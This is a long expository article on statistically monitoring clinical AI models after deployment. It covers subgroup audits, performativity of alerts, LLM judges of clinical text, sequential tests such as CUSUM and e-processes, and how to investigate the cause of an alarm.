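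A weighted audit concentrates on images that the model nearly flagged. Suppose the 690 unflagged images with the highest estimates contain 25 of the 35 missed cases, and the remaining 4,000 contain 10. A specialist who reads 345 of the 690 and 155 of the 4,000 finds about 13 missed cases, compared with about four in a simple random sample of the same size. Each image read from the 690 represents two images, and each one read from the 4,000 represents about 26. An analyst who scaled up the 13 without these weights would estimate about 120 missed cases instead of 35.

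This audit hardly improves the estimate of the number of missed cases. The margin of error is about ±32, compared with ±33 for the random audit, because the estimate depends heavily on whether the specialist happens to pick one of the 10 cases that the model confidently missed. Reading 200 of the 690 and 300 of the 4,000 finds only eight cases but narrows the margin to ±26, so the best audit for collecting errors to study doesn't give the most precise count. If the model doesn't recognise the disease in minority patients at all, most of their missed cases may have very low estimates, and a weighted audit would concentrate on the wrong cases. Dolin and colleagues say that methods of choosing which cases experts should review need more research.

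Linkage means searching later records, such as a cancer register, for patients who turned out to have the disease. It takes no specialist's time and can cover everyone, and the MASAI breast screening trial counted interval cancers in much this way. But it is slow. If the hospital allows a year for diagnoses to appear and needs 28 minority cases, a fault that began in January would show up in the spring of the following year. Linkage also counts some patients who became ill only after the X-ray.

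A proxy measure is quicker. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could track how well it predicts 5-day survival. They argue that the proxy need not meet the standards for a substitute endpoint in a drug trial, because a false alarm is much less serious. But a proxy can hide the gaps that subgroup monitoring is meant to find. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. The algorithm predicted costs well, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients.

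### When a correct warning looks wrong

An X-ray model's output doesn't change whether the patient already has the disease. Models that predict future events are harder to check, because doctors may prevent the event. For example, a ward might have 1,000 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without a sepsis alert. Before the alert is turned on, the model flags 100 patients, including 60 of the 80. Its sensitivity is 0.75, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, is 0.60. Once the hospital turns the alert on, doctors treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients early, which prevents half of the deteriorations among those treated.

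| | Output hidden | Doctors treat 80 of the 100; half of deteriorations prevented | Doctors treat all 100; three-quarters prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 36 | 15 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The model is equally accurate in all three columns. Its output changes the treatment, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict, an effect called performativity. A hospital that looked only at the log and the outcomes might turn off the alert in the right-hand column, even though it prevents 45 deteriorations.

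Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh described the problem in a 2019 article, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argued that using a model changes decisions and therefore outcomes, which changes the relationship between patients' features and outcomes that the model had learned. They proposed modelling the outcome and the interventions together. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They agreed about the problem but said that this remedy was not enough. A doctor needs to know the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. Past patients who looked very ill often got treatment and recovered, so a model that merely learns from their records may rate similar patients as low-risk.

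Retraining can make this worse. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* describes a simulation of intensive care in which a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining on outcomes that its own use had changed.

Performativity can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The next version of the model, trained on those deaths, gives such patients no chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*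 works out when this can happen, and adds that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients may be a sign of benefit. So a hospital can't tell whether a model is helping just from whether its measured accuracy falls or holds steady.

Drug researchers face a similar difficulty, called confounding by indication. They want to know what the drug does, whereas a hospital checking a sepsis model wants to know what would have happened without the treatment. The hospital has the advantage of a log that records the output that prompted the treatment, but the log doesn't include everything else the doctor noticed.

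### Using only untreated patients

Nobody has altered the outcomes of untreated patients, so a hospital might monitor only them. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. AUROC and other overall measures are unsuitable, since untreated patients are mostly those at low risk. The hospital should instead compare patients with the same estimate. Suppose that among untreated patients with an estimated risk of 30%, 20% deteriorate in spring and 28% in autumn. This rise of 8 points is good evidence of a change if one of two conditions holds:

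- **Conditional exchangeability.** Doctors decide whom to treat using only the model's estimate and other recorded facts, so untreated patients are typical of everyone with the same estimate and the same recorded facts.
- **Constant selection bias.** Doctors also respond to things that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks, but to the same extent throughout. The untreated patients are healthier than the rest by a constant amount, which cancels out when the hospital compares spring with autumn.

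Doctors' trust in a model can undermine the second condition. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues give the example of TREWS, a sepsis alert. Clinicians' earlier experience with TREWS affected how likely they were to engage with it. If trust grows, the patients left untreated in autumn may differ from those left untreated in spring. Too much trust also leaves very few high-risk patients untreated, and the team's simulations showed that this could delay the detection of a real decline in performance.

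Feng and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of monitoring a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Some used weights, as in the correction for verification bias. If only 10% of patients of a certain kind go without a follow-up appointment, each patient without one counts as ten. Other methods looked for any subgroup in which the model's estimates were too extreme, and these generally detected a decline best in simulations. They don't need weights, but an alarm may come from a small group for which the model was poorly calibrated from the start. Ignoring treatment gave erratic results. This method was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, partly because the positive predictive value had dropped as soon as doctors began to act on the model.

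Three of the six designs assigned patients to a follow-up appointment at random, which makes the weights exact. Random assignment sped up detection only in some situations. It can also be used only when either choice is acceptable, so a hospital could not randomly withhold antibiotics from sepsis patients.

### Hiding the output from some patients' doctors

A hospital can instead hide the model's output for a random sample of patients, whose doctors then give the usual care. Feng, Phillips and colleagues call this the best approach from a statistical point of view. It shows how accurate the model would be under usual care, provided doctors treat these patients as they would if the model didn't exist. Once staff rely on the alert, they may not do so, because they could take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The screen should therefore show that no result is available.

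The harm done by withholding alerts depends on how well they work. In the example with 80 patients treated, the alert prevents 24 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. A hospital that hides the output for 10% of patients and wants 28 minority cases among them needs 70,000 patients. This assumes that the minority again makes up 5% of patients and deteriorates as often as everyone else. About 168 of the 7,000 patients without an alert would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it. Hiding the output only for 350 minority patients would yield the same 28 cases with about eight preventable deteriorations, but all eight would be in the group the check is supposed to protect.

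Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, liken this design to a perpetual randomised trial and object that it may put patients at risk once the model is part of standard care. This is a strong objection to hiding a proven alert indefinitely, but a much weaker one when the model is new or has just changed substantially, because nobody yet knows whether the alert helps.

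### Modelling the treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. Let e be the change that the alert causes in the overall rate of deterioration. Then

e = (average effect of treatment × share of patients treated, with the alert) − (the same product, without the alert)

In the sepsis example, nobody got early treatment before the alert. Afterwards 80 of 1,000 patients did, which prevented 24 deteriorations, so treatment lowered the risk of those who got it by 0.30 on average. That makes e = −0.30 × 0.08, or −0.024. The corrected figures are

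true positive predictive value = 0.36 − (e ÷ 0.10) = 0.60

true sensitivity = 1 − 0.020 ÷ (0.056 − e) = 0.75

Here 0.10 is the share of patients the model flags, 0.020 is the share who deteriorate without a flag, and 0.056 is the share who deteriorate in total. Both results match the figures from before the alert went live.

No patient loses the alert under this method, but the result is only as accurate as the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital believed treatment prevented three-quarters of deteriorations instead of half, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 0.72 and could overlook a real decline. The estimate usually comes from health records, which reintroduces confounding by indication. A randomised trial of the treatment would be a better source, if one exists for similar patients.

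In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, when the alert raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, but the simulations had the right causal structure built in, which a hospital can't confirm. The method also assumes that the model makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and affects care only through alerts. A sensible compromise might be to hide the model's output briefly after each major update and use the result to check the correction.

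### Models that write text

A model that summarises a patient's record or drafts a reply has no single correct answer to match, since two good summaries can differ in almost every sentence. Clinicians can grade the text against a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness, but this is slow. *Artificial Authority* reviews a study by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about ten minutes to grade a summary and a model took 22 seconds.

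Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement between models' grades and clinicians' grades ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often models agreed with clinicians and how often clinicians agreed with each other on the same kinds of task. Newer versions of the models they tested as judges have since been released.

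| Answers being graded | Agreement between physicians | Best of three leading models, with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Published *NEJM* cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The last column overstates the models' performance because it shows only the best model for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the landmark cases, the other two agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. The researchers got more consistent results by training a small model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. This model reached the physicians' level of agreement on three of the five tasks and can run on a hospital's own computers, but it also learns the habits of the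 physicians who scored its training cases, including any leniency.

Agreement also varies by criterion. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* reports agreement in judging answers to patients' questions about their eyes, using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On accuracy, kappa was 0.79 between the model and the senior ophthalmologist and 0.66 between the two clinicians. On completeness, it was 0.44 between the model and the ophthalmologist and 0.57 between the clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

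High agreement can also hide missed errors. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German hospital documents. In detecting errors in letters to patients, the models' chance-corrected agreement with experts was typically about 0.84, but the share of harmful errors caught ranged from 13% to 90%. The setup that caught the most had the lowest agreement, 0.52. The explanation is probably the same as for plain accuracy in the X-ray example. Most passages contain no error, so a judge that passes nearly everything agrees with the experts nearly all the time.

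Pakull's team also asked the model judges to choose between two discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Reversing the order changed 17% to 34% of the choices, and every judge switched towards the model's text more often than towards the person's. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* similarly found that model graders preferred AI-written replies to clinicians' drafts. Buckley and colleagues found that judges did not consistently prefer their own model's answers, but a judge could still favour machine-written text in general.

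A judge with a constant bias can still detect change, just as a constant selection bias does not distort a comparison over time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. A hospital could still use such a judge to tell whether quality was falling, as long as it kept the same version. To learn how many errors reach patients, it would need clinicians to audit the notes the judge passes. If the judge passed 9,600 notes and clinicians found errors in 6 of a random sample of 200, the hospital could estimate that about 290 of the 9,600 contained errors.

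### What a hospital can watch without a reference diagnosis

A hospital can track a model's inputs and outputs immediately. For inputs, it can track patients' ages, image brightness and the share of missing values. For outputs, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists the model's confidence, how often it gives each answer, and entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the possible answers. These checks are good at catching sudden technical faults. A kidney model in Toronto that flagged every image would have stood out on the first day.

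But a change in these measures does not always mean harm. If the condition in the X-ray example became twice as common, the share of images flagged in the majority would rise from 6.6% to 8.2% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Dolin and colleagues therefore test separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance. Some hospitals also track how much weight a model gives each input. Feng, Phillips and colleagues warn that a change in these weights shows only that the inputs have changed, since a model can keep giving weight to a measurement that no longer predicts anything.

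Harm can also occur with almost no visible change. If the model's sensitivity for the minority fell from 0.86 to 0.65, it would flag 310 of their images a year instead of 331. That is a drop of 21, and chance alone can move the count by more than 30. Concept drift may not show in the inputs at all.

Overrides, the cases in which clinicians dismiss the model's output, come closer to measuring whether it is useful. El Arab and colleagues say that monitoring should include this kind of user feedback. Overrides may rise because the model has got worse or because tired staff have stopped reading its alerts, and they may fall because the model has improved or because staff have stopped questioning it. They also provide little information about missed cases, because a clinician who sees no flag has nothing to dismiss.

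All these measures are more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding whether a model is safe. For example, if the log shows that one clinic has installed a new scanner, the hospital can devote its next 500 specialist readings to unflagged images from that scanner.

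## Testing repeatedly for a fall in performance

Even with a steady supply of reference diagnoses, a hospital has to decide whether a run of missed cases is due to chance or to a real decline in performance. Dolin and colleagues propose replacing the occasional manual checks that are common now with two separate statistical tests that have stated error rates.

### A test for changed data and a test for lost performance

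The data test compares recent patients and inputs with those from before the model's release. The performance test compares a measure of accuracy, M, at the same two times. If τ is the largest fall that the hospital will tolerate, the two hypotheses are

H₀: M before − M now ≤ τ

H₁: M before − M now > τ

Only the performance test shows whether patients are at greater risk. With enough images, the data test detects changes that don't matter. The hospital group with the invented X-ray model processes about 8,300 images a month. If its patients' ages have a standard deviation of 18 years, a five-month difference between this month's mean age and last year's would be statistically significant but would hardly affect anyone's diagnosis. The data test can also miss a large fall in sensitivity for the minority.

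Dolin and colleagues run the performance test only after finding a change in the data, so they need fewer reference diagnoses. Their data stage includes a check for concept drift, but this check also needs reference diagnoses. A hospital that skipped the drift check to save effort and tested only the inputs might never reach the performance test.

They also describe a version of the performance test that compares current accuracy with a fixed minimum. This version can detect poor performance in groups for which the model has been inaccurate from the start. If sensitivity in the minority was 0.65 on the first day and has stayed there, a test for a fall would miss the problem, but a test against a minimum of 0.80 would detect it. A third test checks whether the model is getting different patients wrong, since errors can become concentrated in one group while average accuracy stays the same.

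Dolin and colleagues suggest that the test for a fall can help to demonstrate sustained performance. Under their hypotheses, however, the absence of an alarm means only that the hospital has not shown a decline, and with ten cases it would have little chance of showing one. To show that performance has held up, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses, as in a non-inferiority trial. If sensitivity in the minority is still 0.86, the hospital would need about 350 cases for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.81. Collecting that many cases would take three and a half years from the minority alone, or two months from all patients.

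### Why an ordinary test cannot simply be repeated

If a hospital tests 20 subgroups every month at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it can expect

20 × 12 × 0.05 = 12 false alarms a year

If the groups don't overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm in any month is 64%. Staff who investigate a dozen false alarms a year will probably take later alarms less seriously.

Repeatedly testing accumulating data also increases the chance of a false alarm, even when only one group is monitored. With ten evenly spaced tests, each at the 5% level, the total chance is about 19%.

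The Bonferroni correction would divide 5% by the 240 tests in a year, giving a threshold of 0.0002. About eight minority patients with the condition arrive each month, and at that threshold the hospital would raise an alarm only if the model missed at least six of them. Even if sensitivity had fallen to 0.65, this would happen only about once in 40 months. The correction would therefore prevent true alarms as well as false ones. Part of the problem is that each monthly test ignores the evidence from earlier months.

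### A test that updates after every patient

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps that evidence. The MaxSPRT that vaccine researchers use is derived from it, but Wald's test compares two specific rates that the user chooses in advance. For the minority in the X-ray example, these could be the expected miss rate of 0.14 and a rate of 0.35, which would be a serious decline in performance.

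The test keeps a running total, which changes each time the hospital learns the result for a patient who has the condition. The change is the logarithm of how much more probable that result is under the higher miss rate:

missed case: ln(0.35 / 0.14) = +0.916

detected case: ln(0.65 / 0.86) = −0.280

A miss counts for more than a detection because misses are rarer, and so more informative, when the model is working properly. The hospital stops when the total reaches either of two limits. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of overlooking a real decline, they are

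upper limit: ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77

lower limit: ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56

The hospital concludes that sensitivity has fallen if the test reaches the upper limit, and that it has not fallen if the test reaches the lower limit. Here is a short example of such a test.

| Patient with the condition | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | −0.28 |
| 2 | Missed | 0.64 |
| 3 | Detected | 0.36 |
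| 4 | Detected | 0.08 |
| 5 | Missed | 0.99 |
| 6 | Missed | 1.91 |
| 7 | Detected | 1.63 |
| 8 | Missed | 2.55 |
| 9 | Detected | 2.27 |
| 10 | Detected | 1.99 |
| 11 | Missed | 2.90 (alarm) |

If the decline is real, the total rises by an average of 0.35 × 0.916 − 0.65 × 0.280, or 0.139, per patient. It ends at the upper limit 80% of the time and at the lower limit 20% of the time, so its average final value is 0.80 × 2.77 − 0.20 × 1.56, or 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.139 gives an average of about 14 patients, or seven weeks of minority cases. If sensitivity is still 0.86, the average is about 12.

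This is an approximation, because the total moves in jumps and usually overshoots a limit. By exact calculation, the sequential test needs an average of about 16 patients when the decline is real, with error rates of roughly 4% and 18%. The single test at a fixed sample size needed 28, so sequential testing saves considerable time. For a smaller fall, to a sensitivity of 0.80, a sequential test with the matching rates would need about 140 patients on average, compared with 229 for the fixed-size test.

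In 2003 David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that a version of the test could have drawn attention to Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients, well before his crimes came to light.

The test ends once it reaches a conclusion, which is a problem for a model in routine use. Six detections in a row from the start take the total to −1.68, and the hospital concludes that performance has not fallen. If the scanner breaks the following week, the test is no longer running to detect any fall in performance that results.

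### Watching for a decline that could begin at any time

The hospital could ignore the lower limit and keep counting, but the total would then sink further with every good month. After a good year it would be around −11, and a new decline would have to cancel all of that before raising an alarm. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised for factories, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

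new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

The scores are the same as before. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that the chart can detect a decline quickly even after a long good spell, because good results can't accumulate to offset later bad ones.

A CUSUM has no lower limit and no end, so it will eventually give a false alarm. Its users therefore set the alarm line according to the average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm, rather than a 5% error rate. For the X-ray example, an alarm line of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 700 minority cases, or once in seven years. If sensitivity drops to 0.65, the alarm comes after about 25 cases on average, or three months. The 11 patients in the table would bring the chart to 3.18, and one more miss would trigger the alarm.

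Reducing false alarms adds little delay in detecting a real fall. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a review of these methods, Halme and Koivunen (2026) show that the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. In this example, doubling the time between false alarms adds only about five cases to the delay. They also report a proof that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for the same average run length. The proof assumes that the results are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known, but a hospital cannot be sure that either assumption holds.

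The choice of the higher rate affects how small a fall the chart can detect. With scores built for a miss rate of 0.35, the total tends to rise only if the true miss rate is above 0.23. If sensitivity slips from 0.86 to 0.80, the total keeps drifting back to zero, and the chart may not signal for years. A second chart built for a miss rate of 0.20 would detect this fall, but it would need more than a hundred cases. Gradual declines are even harder to detect because they pass through the small falls first, and Dolin and colleagues list them as an open problem.

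Hospitals can also adjust the scores for how difficult each case is. Suppose a decline multiplies the odds of a miss by 3.3, as when the miss rate rises from 0.14 to 0.35. Missing an obvious case, with an expected miss rate of 0.05, then adds 1.09 to the total, while missing a faint one, with an expected rate of 0.40, adds 0.54. This prevents a run of hard cases from looking like a decline. But the adjustment should use features such as the size of the shadow on the X-ray, and not the patient's group. If the hospital sets a higher expected miss rate for the minority, the extra misses in that group will count as normal performance.

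For a sepsis alert, the chart also needs outcomes that the hospital has corrected for the treatment effects that Ansari and colleagues describe.

### Tests that stay valid whenever someone stops

Wald's test and the CUSUM both require the hospital to follow a rule set in advance. In practice, committees look at results whenever they happen to meet, and stop because of outside events such as a loss of funding or a press inquiry. A newer family of methods allows for this by using the e-process, a measure of evidence whose average value is at most 1 if nothing is wrong, no matter when the committee chooses to stop.

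The X-ray scores already provide one. Start at 1, multiply by 2.5 (0.35 / 0.14) for each miss and by 0.756 (0.65 / 0.86) for each detection. If sensitivity is still 0.86, the average multiplier is

0.14 × 2.5 + 0.86 × 0.756 = 1

This works like betting against the model at fair odds. Someone who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So a hospital that raises an alarm when the value reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often it looks. The 11 patients in the table were enough for Wald's test, but they bring the value here only to 18.2, because a test that lets the hospital stop at any time needs more evidence.

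The disadvantage is larger if the decline begins late. After 100 normal cases the value is typically about 1/77,000, so detecting a fall in sensitivity to 0.65 would take roughly another 100 cases, compared with 25 for the CUSUM.

| Method | Best use | Control of false alarms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | A single decision, such as whether an update did harm | About 5% per test | Ends once it reaches a decision |
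| CUSUM | Continuous monitoring | One per 700 cases on average, with an alarm line of 4 | A false alarm comes sooner or later |
| E-process | Checks at unplanned times | At most 5% in total, however long it runs | Slow if the decline begins late |

The CUSUM seems the best default for the fixed list of groups that a hospital monitors all year. An e-process suits a question with a clear start date but no known end date for the data, such as whether a new scanner has lowered sensitivity.

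### False alarms across many groups

Twenty CUSUMs that each give a false alarm once in seven years will together give about three a year. This assumes that each group has 100 cases a year, which is generous. To bring the total down to one a year, the hospital would have to limit each chart to one false alarm in 20 years by raising the alarm line to about 5. The average delay in detecting a fall to 0.65 would then grow from about 25 cases to about 33, or four months, which is still far shorter than with the corrected monthly test.

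Statisticians usually want more than a low yearly rate of false alarms. They may want to limit the chance of any false alarm, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that CUSUMs can't guarantee either at every stopping time. Even if no group has declined, a CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, and if a hospital stops to report at that moment, every alarm it reports is false. Raising the alarm line delays that false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

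They compromise by letting the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Suppose a hospital expects to monitor for up to 24 months before reporting, and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% by then. It sets the permitted error per month at 0.10 / 24, or about 0.004. If performance never falls in any group, the average wait for the first false alarm across all the groups is at least 240 months.

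One of their procedures also requires less evidence from each group when performance seems to have fallen in several groups at once. Four groups can trigger an alarm together if each has a quarter of the evidence that one group would need alone. This suits hospitals because a faulty software update or a damaged image feed is likely to affect more than one group. The procedure also allows groups to overlap, as women and the over-75s do. In simulations it found more of the real changes, and found them sooner, than a CUSUM that the researchers had adjusted to control the same error. None of their experiments used data from a clinical model.

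How strict the test should be depends on what happens after an alarm. Three false alarms a year are tolerable if each one leads a specialist to re-read 50 X-rays, but not if each one leads the hospital to switch the model off.

### How the methods have performed so far

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In 2022, Feng, Phillips and colleagues urged hospitals to adopt control charts for AI and illustrated them with an invented model that forecasts blood pressure. One simulated patient arrived at each time point, and the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed at point 30. The CUSUM chart, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, raised an alarm at point 35. That is fast, but this was a single run with a fairly large shift, and every patient's outcome was known immediately. They acknowledged that very few studies had tested such monitoring on medical data, and that the charts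 came from factories, where data are much more uniform. A flu season alone can set off an alarm unless the hospital builds the expected seasonal pattern into the chart.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) reports a less favourable simulation, in which a CUSUM tracked the gap in error rates between groups of artificial patients. It detected 40 of 48 planted shifts and gave 27 false alarms. Whether it failed depended much more on the randomly generated set of patients than on the disease. An alarm threshold that worked for one set did not work for another, so a hospital probably shouldn't use a threshold chosen by another hospital or the developer. The project was small and used only artificial data, but the concern is plausible.

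Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They installed a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts and ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images. Some of the team work for the company that makes the platform. At one trust, the team charted how often each product reported each finding in 898 X-rays, after adjusting for age and sex. They designed the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report a finding, and used 5,000 simulated runs per finding to set limits that gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm.

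Four findings set off alarms, three for one product and one for the other. One of the three was an apparent drop in reports of calcium in the aorta. The researchers take the small number as a sign that the method won't overwhelm staff. But they didn't correct for the number of charts, and they say some alarms may be due to chance. If each product had reported 20 findings, there would have been 80 charts, and chance alone would have produced about four alarms. Nobody compared the outputs with reference diagnoses, so it is impossible to say whether any of the four alarms reflected a real decline in performance or whether a decline went undetected.

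The platform also flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual. The researchers set the cut-off near the 90th percentile, so the platform would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection, and the count is weak evidence of image quality. Most of the flagged images did, however, have a visible problem, such as a badly positioned patient.

At the study's second trust, the four X-ray readers' estimated agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The trend was statistically significant in a regression on all four readers together, but none of their individual CUSUMs crossed its limit. Pooling the readers' data revealed a change that the separate charts missed, as it can with small groups of patients. The study lost the trust's other monitoring data because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days. A hospital that waits a year for reference diagnoses has to keep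 its logs for more than a year.

All the detection delays given above come from calculations or simulations, and there is little evidence from live care. El Arab and colleagues describe a few real examples, including a model for blood cultures that Schinkel and colleagues (2023) followed in real time while hiding its output from clinicians. The model's performance stayed stable, so the study doesn't show how quickly the monitoring would have caught a decline. According to El Arab and colleagues, an earlier survey of the field, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the research was sparse and heterogeneous.

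Real data show that the choice of measure matters. Guan and colleagues cite a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, in which the models' ability to rank patients by risk held steady over nine years while their calibration got worse. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the decline in calibration.

Dolin and colleagues' framework does not cover models that write text, which need a somewhat different approach. One check is to ask the model the same questions at intervals, which requires no new reference diagnoses. Guan and colleagues describe a study that gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This kind of check can detect changes in the model, but it can't detect changes in the patients.

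### Whether monitoring helps patients

No trial has yet shown that monitoring a clinical model improves patients' health. El Arab and colleagues found almost no trials of monitoring systems, even though trials of the models themselves have become common.

The closest evidence comes from surgery. In a randomised trial that Duclos and colleagues published in 2020, some hospitals used control charts to track the results of their operations for two years. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a review that includes the trial, reports that major adverse events within 30 days fell by 0.9 percentage points more in those hospitals than in the others (95% interval 0.4 to 1.4). That is about one fewer patient with a major adverse event for every 110 operations, a large benefit for a monitoring method. However, the hospitals also had local staff whose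 job was to promote the programme, so the charts may not account for the whole difference. Surgeons can also change how they operate when a chart shows worse results, whereas a hospital that buys a model from a company may be able to do little except complain to the company or stop using the model.

A similar trial for clinical models would be hard to run. Suppose minority sensitivity falls from 0.86 to 0.65 in one hospital group in ten in a given year, and a CUSUM chart prevents 15 missed cases in each of those groups. Averaged over all the groups using the chart, that is 1.5 fewer missed cases per group a year, out of about 300. Detecting such a difference would take about 2,000 hospital groups with the chart and another 2,000 without it.

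Researchers could instead test the monitoring directly. They could run a copy of the model whose output is not used in patient care, secretly degrade some of its input images, and measure how long each hospital takes to notice and how often it raises a false alarm. No patient would be at risk, and a few dozen hospitals might be enough. This would not prove that monitoring saves lives, but it would measure real delays instead of simulating them, including the weeks an alarm can wait before someone reads it.

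## Finding the cause of a signal and responding

Whoever investigates an alarm has to find its cause before choosing a remedy. Retraining a model when the fault is in a scanner wastes months, and switching the model off at once may take it away from patients for whom it works well. Drug safety investigators also look for the cause first, usually starting with a single patient.

### Judging whether a drug caused a reaction

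In the earlier example, an 80-year-old woman developed hepatitis a week after she started an antibiotic. Investigators check whether the timing makes sense and whether anything else could explain the hepatitis, such as a virus or another drug (too much paracetamol, for instance, can damage the liver). They also check whether she recovered after she stopped the antibiotic, a step called dechallenge. If she did, the antibiotic is more likely to be the cause. Rechallenge, which means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns, provides stronger evidence, but few doctors would deliberately risk a second bout of hepatitis.

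The WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) developed with WHO's monitoring programme, sorts such cases into six categories.

| Category | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, the patient improves after stopping, and any rechallenge brings the reaction back |
| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping |
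| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Investigators need more data and expect to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

If the woman recovered and tests ruled out other causes, her case would be "probable". Dechallenge doesn't help when the harm is permanent, such as a stroke, or when the product is a vaccine, which can't be withdrawn after the injection.

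Experts often disagree about these categories. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017), Mouton, Mehta and colleagues had two experienced raters judge each of 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. The raters chose the same category in 34 cases. Of their 96 ratings, 30 were "possible", 34 were "unlikely" and only 8 were "certain". Another method, a flowchart of fixed questions meant to make judgements more consistent, produced agreement in only 22 cases.

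UMC usually needs more than one report before it announces a signal. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, its staff review a series of similar cases using criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. These include how strong the association is, whether different studies agree and whether larger doses do more harm.

For common events, a careful review of cases isn't enough to find the cause. Suppose a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 10 to 13 per 1,000 patients. The drug causes three of the 13, but nobody can tell which three, and a reviewer would probably call all 13 "possible". Only a comparison with similar patients who didn't take the drug can reveal the excess, so investigators then turn to health records or a trial.

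### Rerunning a model

Running the stored input again is the equivalent of rechallenge for a clinical model. Balendran and colleagues recommend first reproducing the error and then doing ablation studies, in which investigators remove or replace one component at a time to find which one caused the error.

The first rerun should use the same model version, threshold and settings as the original run. If the output differs from the logged output, the log may list the wrong version, or the image may have changed. Models that generate text often give a different answer each time, so investigators may need to run the same input 20 times and count how often the error appears.

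If the error does recur, the investigators look for a fault in one of four places.

| Fault in | Example | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An ageing scanner produces dark images | Correct the brightness and rerun |
| Software | A program converts or compresses the image badly | Give the model the original file |
| Model | Training included too few patients of this kind | See whether errors persist with good images and working software |
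| Use | Staff misread the display or use the model on unsuitable patients | Compare the output with what staff saw and did |

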